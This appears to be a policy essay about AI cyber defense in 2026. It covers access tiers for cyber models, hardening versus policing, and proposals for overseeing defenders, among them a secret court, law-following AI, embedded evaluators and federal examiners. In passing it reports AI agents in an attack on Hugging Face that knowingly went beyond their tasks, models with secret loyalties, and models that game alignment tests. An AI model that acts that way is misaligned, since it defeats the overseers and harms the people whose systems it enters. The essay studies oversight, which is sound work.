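The day after METR published its report, more than 100 companies called for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defense. Their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (August 27), warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. The first signatories included Anthropic, Google and Perplexity (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). OpenAI also lists Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face itself. The total later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

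The signatories mostly want every organization to harden its systems by fixing its most dangerous weaknesses, limiting what each user and program may do, and checking that the fixes work. They want governments to pay for this where hospitals and water utilities cannot, and AI companies to provide models, money and practical help. They also write that "no single company should control the future", and they recommend cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models only for the hardest problems.

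OpenAI had its own program for this, called Daybreak. On August 10 it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too many of their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the release came days after OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, for reaching critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

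A defender's gains depended on its level of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test of how often each model would carry out advanced security requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
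| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red access | 95.0% |

These percentages measure willingness more than skill. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to these requests, although it may help with simpler work. Professionals therefore needed Red access to test a serious attack.

OpenAI can also take access away, as it did about a week before the letter, when it removed several researchers' access to its vetted-defender program. A researcher who lost Red access would go from a model that completes 95 of 100 such requests to one that completes one or two. OpenAI may have had good reasons in each case, and a program that never removed anyone would be easy to abuse. But the ability to remove access gives OpenAI some power over the people who look for flaws, including those who might look for flaws in its own products.

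The program gives its members little power over others. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* allows them to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In November the company introduced a specialist model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets. That is a sensible response to the July attack on Hugging Face, but it depends on the training working. The agents in that attack acted even though they understood that they were going beyond their tasks.

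OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on September 3, committed $1 billion to help essential services around the world, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the help consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. A water utility can use a credit to check its software with OpenAI's model, but not to hire an engineer to install the fixes. By that date OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organizations and workspaces, some of them in defense and law enforcement. This was roughly ten times as many as Anthropic had announced for Glasswing in June, but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thought would need such tools. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, the model it had delayed in August and still rated as critical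 for hacking ability.

### Which requests need access to other people's systems

On October 21, OpenAI followed the letter with a blueprint for governments. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. The company wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the services that host and run models, the organizations that offer AI products, and users.

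The table sorts the main requests in the letter and the blueprint by the kind of defense they involve.

| Request | Kind of defense | Whose activity someone has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Fix insecure software and weak access controls | Hardening | Nobody else's |
| Give defenders advanced AI, training and money | Hardening | Only that of defenders who use the restricted models |
| Require developers, hosts, product makers and users to secure their own systems | Hardening, unless hosts must inspect what customers run | Possibly customers' |
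| Strengthen the monitoring of AI agents | Policing | A developer's own agents, and perhaps its customers' |
| Make the identities of AI agents traceable | Policing | Anyone who uses an agent |
| Share information about threats and impose costs on attackers | Policing | Suspected attackers' |
| Help developers and governments monitor and coordinate a slower pace of AI development | Policing | Rival developers' |

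The blueprint defers the last request to a separate set of proposals on pacing, an idea Amodei had championed in September. Of the other requests, the duty on hosts could become the most intrusive. A host can secure its data center by patching its machines and checking employees' passwords. But if it must also make sure that nobody uses its machines for an attack, it has to look at what its customers' models are doing. Microsoft proposed something close to this in 2023, when it called for duties to know "one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) includes that proposal in a comparison of what five large developers want from governments.

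Watching hosts works only if the hosts cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run. Companies already sell the technology behind fifteen of them, but the methods are ready only for a cooperative host whose users have low or medium ability. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models. Users can also remove safeguards inside a model by training it further, although controls outside the model may survive. A law that made hosts watch their customers would therefore reveal very little about a hostile state, though it would reveal a lot about people who rent computers from law-abiding companies.

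### The autumn attacks

The warning in the August letter soon began to come true. In November Britain's cyber agency reported more attacks by people using AI agents.

The agency also thought good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. So for these attacks, defenders mostly needed to take steps they already knew how to take, few of which require access to anyone else's computers.

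Suppose, for example, that attackers make 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over many organizations. Those with good security stop 98% of attempts, and the others stop 60%. The table shows how many attacks succeed, with and without a police force that prevents half of all attempts.

| Organizations with good security | Successful attacks without policing | Successful attacks if police prevent half of attempts |
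|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| 90% | 5,800 | 2,900 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, raising the share of well-protected organizations from 50% to 90% prevents more successful attacks than having police stop half of all attempts. To do as well by policing alone, police would have to stop about 72% of attempts, many of them from abroad. The numbers are invented, and the calculation favors hardening in one way, because real attackers can concentrate on the organizations with the worst security.

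Some attacks would also succeed despite hardening. If cheap AI allowed ten times as many attempts, 20,000 would succeed even if every organization had good security. Society may be able to live with that many ordinary thefts. But if one of the 20,000 attacks could cut off a country's power for a month, people would want somebody to stop it beforehand.

The British finding covers only attacks the agency had seen, and the most skillful attackers are the most likely to stay hidden. Hundreds of cooperating agents got into Hugging Face, a technically skilled company. If the recent lag holds, criminals may be able to download models of similar strength in about six months. The autumn attacks are therefore good evidence against giving a guard broad new powers now, but weaker evidence about what defenders will need in a year.

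### New results on encryption

Encryption protects messages even from the companies that carry them, so an AI that could break it would give its owner police-like access to communications without a warrant or anyone's consent. In November, an unreleased Claude model produced new results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

A new method of attack can greatly weaken a code without breaking it. Suppose the best known attack on a code takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem, and a model finds one that takes n raised to the power log₂ n. If n is 1,024, the number of steps falls from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. That is still far too many to carry out in practice, so the model's owner could not yet read anybody's messages, but the owner would know before anyone else that the code was much weaker than its users believed.

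Publishing such a weakness is a form of hardening, because designers can then avoid it. But if a developer finds one with an internal model, only the developer has the result until it chooses to publish, and outsiders cannot know what the model can do. If the model broke a widely used code, the company would have to decide whom to tell first, and publishing immediately could put everyone who used the code at risk.

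Separate findings, still unpublished, concern cryptography in current use. Outsiders cannot judge how serious they are, who else has them, or whether anyone is using them.

This secrecy makes sense because publishing a working attack before people have replaced the old codes would help thieves. But the agencies that can best warn the public about a broken code often belong to governments that also want to read foreign messages. During the switch to new codes, whoever has the method might be able to read messages that everyone else believes are private. Anyone who has stored old encrypted traffic could also decrypt it later, and no patch will protect messages already sent.

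### Chips abroad and Chinese models at home

The American government also extended its reach over laboratories. Export controls on advanced chips do not by themselves stop a foreign developer from renting the same chips in another country's data center. A US rule of November 19 deals with this remote use. To follow such a rule, a data center would need to know who its customers really are and how much computing power they use. The government gets some of the access needed to police laboratories, but data center owners do most of the monitoring.

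Such a rule could slow the spread of strong open-weight models if their developers depend on rented chips. For example, a developer that lost this access might release a major model every year instead of every six months.

Slowing a developer's releases from every six months to every year would give defenders about three more months on average, and at most six, just before a release. This assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier when it appears as before. The developer's newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three. The extra time would help a hospital that is replacing old software, but other developers might publish comparable models in the meantime. Losing the chips would also slow a laboratory's medical model as much as its hacking model.

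House committee chairmen proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work.

One argument for such a bar resembles the Pentagon's general worry about models trained by others. A contractor that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not fear that the developer will switch it off or read what employees type, but the model could still contain a secret loyalty. Researchers can examine an open-weight model more freely than a closed one, though they may still miss such a flaw. The proposal would need much less surveillance than a ban on private use, because the government would be setting conditions for its own suppliers. Contractors would still have to find out which models their software tools use, and some may not know.

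### Whose market the rules protect

Rules against open-weight models would also help the companies that sell closed ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses this in connection with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Free and capable alternatives threaten the leading American companies' business, however good Kimi K3 itself is. One anonymous source, described as close to the Trump administration, said that these companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is weak evidence of such lobbying, but the companies clearly have a financial motive for it.

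Spending on defense can serve the same interest. Each subsidized user of Daybreak learns to work with OpenAI's tools and may pay for them later. Another CyberScoop article argues that AI companies' help is welcome, but that they have taken on work governments should lead. It notes that the companies have reason to limit their own liability and embarrassment, while a public agency's job is to protect the country. A company might reasonably stop helping when the publicity fades, even if many small utilities remain exposed.

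The two motives are especially hard to separate in the case of copying. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described users who had manipulated its models into revealing the private reasoning behind their answers, which could help a rival train a similar model. The users had not broken into its databases or read stored conversations. Stopping them served both public safety and OpenAI's income, just as Anthropic's measures against copying had served both public safety and its own income in June. But stopping these users would not have stopped open-weight models from improving. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that copying of this kind could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, and his remark carries some weight because it did not suit his employer.

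Defenders of the safety rules can answer that a danger may be real even if the companies warning of it stand to gain. The British agency, which sells no models, also reported more attacks by people using AI agents. The large developers also lack a common plan. Google joined a July statement endorsing open-weight models, as Pielemeier and colleagues note, and Meta rejects government review before release. Some precautions have cost the companies that took them money. OpenAI slowed its frontier development after July, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and delaying Astra gave competitors a chance to get ahead.

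This answer shows that the danger is real, but a rule against it can still be broader than necessary. A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype built by a company that keeps its models closed. Restrictions on American users would do little to stop foreign criminals from downloading the same files and could take a useful tool from defenders. A small water utility, for example, might be able to afford only a cheap open-weight model to check its software. A ban that went beyond federal contract work could take that model away, and the utility's only alternative might be a subsidized subscription from one of the leading companies.

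## Proposed ways to hold the defenders to account

A water utility that loses its AI security tool, or whose computers an AI guard shuts down by mistake, can now do little except sue or appeal to the company or agency responsible. Researchers, politicians and AI developers have proposed many ways to supervise the defenders, but most of the proposals aim to keep AI safe or prevent coups rather than to help people a defender has wronged. The oldest working model is the supervision of foreign intelligence, where officials also claim to need speed and secrecy.

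### A secret court for secret searches

In the 1970s a Senate investigation found that the FBI and other agencies had spied for years on Americans who had broken no law, including Martin Luther King. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice selects the court's eleven members from ordinary federal judges, for terms of up to seven years.

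Government lawyers must show the judge probable cause that the target works for a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group. They must also explain how they will limit what they keep about other Americans. The target has no lawyer in court and usually never learns of the case. In an emergency the Attorney General can approve surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. An AI guard that had to act within minutes would need a similar rule.

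Since 2008 the court has also supervised surveillance of foreigners abroad. It reviews the agencies' general rules once a year and lets them choose individual targets without its approval. There were about 270,000 targets in 2023. A court supervising an AI guard would probably have to work the same way, because no judge could approve thousands of separate decisions a day.

Between 1979 and 2012 the court refused 11 of roughly 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, answered in 2013 that this count missed the applications the government had changed after judges questioned them. Over three months that year, 24.4% of applications had changed substantially. Judges rarely refuse ordinary wiretaps either, so the refusal rate is weak evidence against the court. The violations that came to light later are much stronger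 evidence:

- In 2009 the court learned that the National Security Agency had been checking new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them met the standard of suspicion that the court had set.
- In 2011 it learned that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under the program for foreigners abroad.
- In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. He then examined 29 other applications. The supporting files for four of them were missing, and he found apparent errors in all the rest.
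- An opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a database of intercepted messages more than 278,000 times. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The judges could not have discovered most of this by themselves, because they saw only what the applicants gave them. The government's own lawyers reported the early violations, and auditors who read the files found later ones. Once the court knew of violations, it could act on them, as in March 2009, when Walton made the agency ask permission for each search of the phone records until it had fixed the problem.

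Congress has since strengthened the court. A 2015 law lets judges hear from outside lawyers, who can argue for privacy, when a case raises a new legal question. It also requires the government to make important rulings public. A 2024 law requires FBI employees to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search the database for information about an American.

People under surveillance still have little remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they could not prove that the agencies would intercept their messages, and the proof they needed was secret. If an AI guard disabled someone's computer, that person would at least know it had stopped working, but might not know who was responsible.

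### AI that refuses illegal orders

In April 2025, Forethought proposed safeguards that depend partly on AI refusing to take part in a coup, whereas the intelligence court depends on officials telling it the truth. Developers would write rules against helping with a coup into the documents that set their models' behavior and into their government contracts. An AI that does research would refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Several independent groups would test whether models followed the rules, and each developer's computer security would have to withstand even its own senior executives.

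Forethought also wants legislatures to have their own technical experts, since a legislature that gets all its advice from the executive cannot easily check the executive. Under its proposals, armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Together, these measures address all three dangers Forethought identifies: an AI workforce that obeys one leader, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

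Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It hopes some will be harder to remove, such as terms of service that the software itself enforces. But having several suppliers also lets an army replace one that refuses too much, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of refusal by proposing that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government serve their users loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Because the threat of prison deters many human henchmen but not AI agents, they propose that the law place duties directly on the agents. This would not require giving the agents any rights.

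Current AI models can read a statute and the court rulings that interpret it. Legal scholars had often imagined translating statutes into computer code instead, which works badly for a phrase like "unreasonable search". Suppose an official tells an AI guard to search a reporter's laptop for leaked documents. A law-following guard would ask for a warrant and, if the official had none, refuse before any search took place, when a refusal helps the reporter most.

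But the law permits much of what people fear. It allows bulk purchases of personal records, and the private-search doctrine lets police repeat a search that a company has already done. An AI defender trained to follow the law could help a government do both, and the government could change the law if it wanted more. The training might also fail, since an AI can recognize a limit and still ignore it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

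### Selling the company's own tools

In the Planned Obsolescence post about overpowering nations, Cotra considered keeping several AI companies equally strong, but this would be hard to arrange and would tighten the race between them. Cotra therefore suggested two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to any willing buyer. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would verify that companies followed both rules.

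The sales rule is easier to verify, because an inspector could compare the models that employees use with those on the price list. But a company could obey the rule and still keep most of its advantage by charging so much, or rationing its computers so tightly, that no customer could run many copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power with their models than ordinary users do. Even if that loose estimate is ten times too high, buying the same model would not put a customer on equal terms, so the rule would also have to cover price and quantity.

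Verifying a model's loyalties is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to game them. An inspector could likewise conclude that a model obeys the law when it has only learned to pass tests of whether it does.

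### Examiners with desks in the building

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei (2026) that AI companies needed closer supervision. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on every frontier developer to slow down and accept embedded evaluators. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

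Anthropic committed to this immediately. By October, six METR employees had workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic believes evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate.

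Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting AI companies set their own pace. He says banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they have the same skills as Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

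The comparison with Andersen is partly unfair. Andersen earned large fees from Enron. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its main assessment of Anthropic that autumn, only free use of the company's models. But turning down money does not give METR any authority. Examiners who need a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, as METR had acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI.

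One could reply to Karpf that no public body yet has the skill to do this work. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier training, and even specialists lack agreed methods. If everyone waited for a capable regulator, nobody outside the companies would examine them until then. This is a good reason to use private examiners now, but not to let companies decide what those examiners may do. A legislature could require companies to admit the examiners, forbid companies to dismiss them, and fund their work through a levy on all developers, while building up a public agency. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so governments can evidently hire at least some of the necessary people.

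### Four layers and no penalties

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of supervision that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
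2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as a finished achievement. The White House later added some pressure by setting a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

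A board committee may well prevent a reckless chief executive from hiding problems, but the directors answer to shareholders, not to the people whose computers an AI might enter. The accord also calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways". That wording covers July's attack on Hugging Face, but not a defensive AI that enters somebody's computer because the AI's owner told it to.

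### What METR could tell the public

METR's study of Anthropic is a good example of what an outside examiner can achieve. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The size of that speedup affects how large a dominant defender's lead could become.

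METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A benchmark that combines many tests showed a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

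Readers can argue about that benchmark, but they cannot see some of METR's other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might keep research from speeding up further. Rivals would most like to have this analysis, but citizens would also need it to judge how soon one company could get far ahead of everyone else.

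Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the key evidence is missing and roughly what it was about. This is much better than silent deletions, though readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

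METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company had announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

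METR had criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic risk report but found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". So even an examiner with no power to give orders can find errors and embarrass a company into correcting them. On November 10, five days after METR published its November assessment, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

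Elected officials learned no more than everyone else. When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to give it the full report or the missing information, but conceded that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work (White 2026). Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could read the report in private, as intelligence committees read secret files, so rivals would learn nothing and there would be a second opinion on METR's judgment. The history of the intelligence court is a good argument for this, because many of its worst problems came to light when someone else read the files.

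### Federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November whose text names no authors, proposes putting government examiners inside the companies. Federal agencies and national laboratories would first agree on a scale of hazards and the safeguards each level requires. The examiners would then have full access to facilities and models to check those safeguards while developers were still building the AI. The proposal is modeled on the supervision of banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories.

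These precedents are also its answer to people who doubt that the government can do the job. They are good evidence that officials can hold and use legal authority inside a private company, but weaker evidence that officials would have the necessary skill. Reactor inspectors can rely on decades of experience with reactors, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

The examiners would deal only with national security and leave business decisions alone. This would protect companies from officials who want to punish them for opinions in a model's output. But the decision to give a new protective model to a bank or a hospital first might count as a business decision, and then nobody would review it. A separate part of the framework requires independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Those tests concern safety and reliability, so a surveillance system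 that worked perfectly could pass them even if no one should be using it.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. This partly answers Karpf's objection, because a law could bind Anthropic even when the rules no longer suited the company.

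By December 4, members of Congress had three serious bills to discuss, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim considers a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models even before internal use, which might have caught the prototype behind July's attack.

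The SAFE AI Act is also one of the few proposals that would help outsiders directly, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a law, but it would not help someone whom a defender searched on purpose. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it at once, the examiners might not start work until mid-2028. However, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work.

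The table compares the main proposals with the intelligence court.

| Arrangement | Under supervision | Supervisors | What they can see | Power to stop an action | Remedy for someone wrongly searched or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence court | Spy agencies | Federal judges | What the government files or reports | Yes | Very little, since most targets never find out |
| Forethought's safeguards | Developers, governments and armies | Independent testers and auditors, with government oversight | Models, training data, code and use of computing power | Partly, if the AI refuses | Aimed at coups, not individual cases |
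| Law-following AI | AI agents | Testers, before use | How the AI responds to illegal orders | Yes, if the AI refuses | Prevention of illegal searches only |
| Cotra's remedies | Developers | A third party | Which models the company uses and how it trains them | Partly, if the AI refuses | Anyone could buy the model |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR and others | Much internal data | No, but they can publish criticism | None |
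| White House accord | Companies that signed | Staff, outside auditors and board members | Safety controls and their results | The company's board can | None |
| November framework | Developers and defense contractors | Federal examiners | Facilities and models | Not clearly defined | Possible damages if a company hid or recklessly ignored risks |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Government evaluators | Models before internal or public use | Yes | Damages for unintended AI actions |

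### Too dangerous to sell but not to use

Precautions against misuse can make exclusive access worse. According to Amodei, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. After those 14 days, its researchers could work with a model that nobody else can buy. Cotra's first remedy would forbid this.

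The wait reduces the company's advantage only slightly. Suppose a withheld model makes the company's research twice as fast as a rival's. Each month of use then adds a month of ordinary progress to the company's lead. If the company withholds the model for six months, its lead grows by six months without the wait and by about five and a half with it.

Selling the model immediately would end the company's exclusive access but also give attackers access to it, which is why Anthropic had held back Mythos. A company could also obey Cotra's rule by not using the model itself. That would be fair, but nobody could then use the model to repair software, and a less careful developer might soon have an equally capable one.

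A narrower rule might keep most of the benefits. Until others could buy a new model, the company could use it for safety tests and hardening, but not for research that extends its lead. Forethought's idea of sharing new abilities with several independent groups would fit this rule well, because those groups could start repairing software too. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who asks a model to make a training program more secure may also ask it to make the program faster. Inspectors would have to read records of what employees did with the model.

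### Checking how defenders use their power

Most of the proposed examiners would study how companies build AI. They might approve a model because it is reliable, hard to steal and obedient, but someone planning illegal surveillance would want the same qualities. To check how a defender uses its power, examiners would need to know whose computers the AI entered, who ordered it to do so, and which customers the company turned away. Bengio's plan for a network of defensive labs left a similar gap.

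Examiners could not check everything a defender does. Suppose a defender takes 100,000 actions a month and examiners check 300 of them at random. If 1% of the actions are wrongful, the examiners have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the only wrongful actions are five that the defender's owner ordered, each against a different journalist, the chance is about 1.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those five, the examiners would need to check about 45,000 actions.

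Random checks are therefore better at finding widespread carelessness than a few deliberate abuses. Examiners need complaints from victims or reports from employees to catch those abuses, and victims can't complain if they don't know what happened. A law could require whoever runs an AI guard to notify computer owners after an entry, as the FBI did in the PlugX operation, and to tell them who authorized it. A judge could delay the notice if it would warn an attacker. The guard should also be unable to alter its own records.

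Federal examiners would face another difficulty because some of the agencies that the November framework relies on for expertise, including intelligence agencies, might also want to use the guard. A complaint about a government search should therefore go to a court or another body that those agencies do not control. That body would need the power to restore access and award compensation without making the victim prove how a secret system worked. It would also have to be quick. A hospital whose computers a guard has shut down by mistake may need a decision within the hour, whereas the Attorney General can wait up to seven days to apply for approval of an emergency wiretap.
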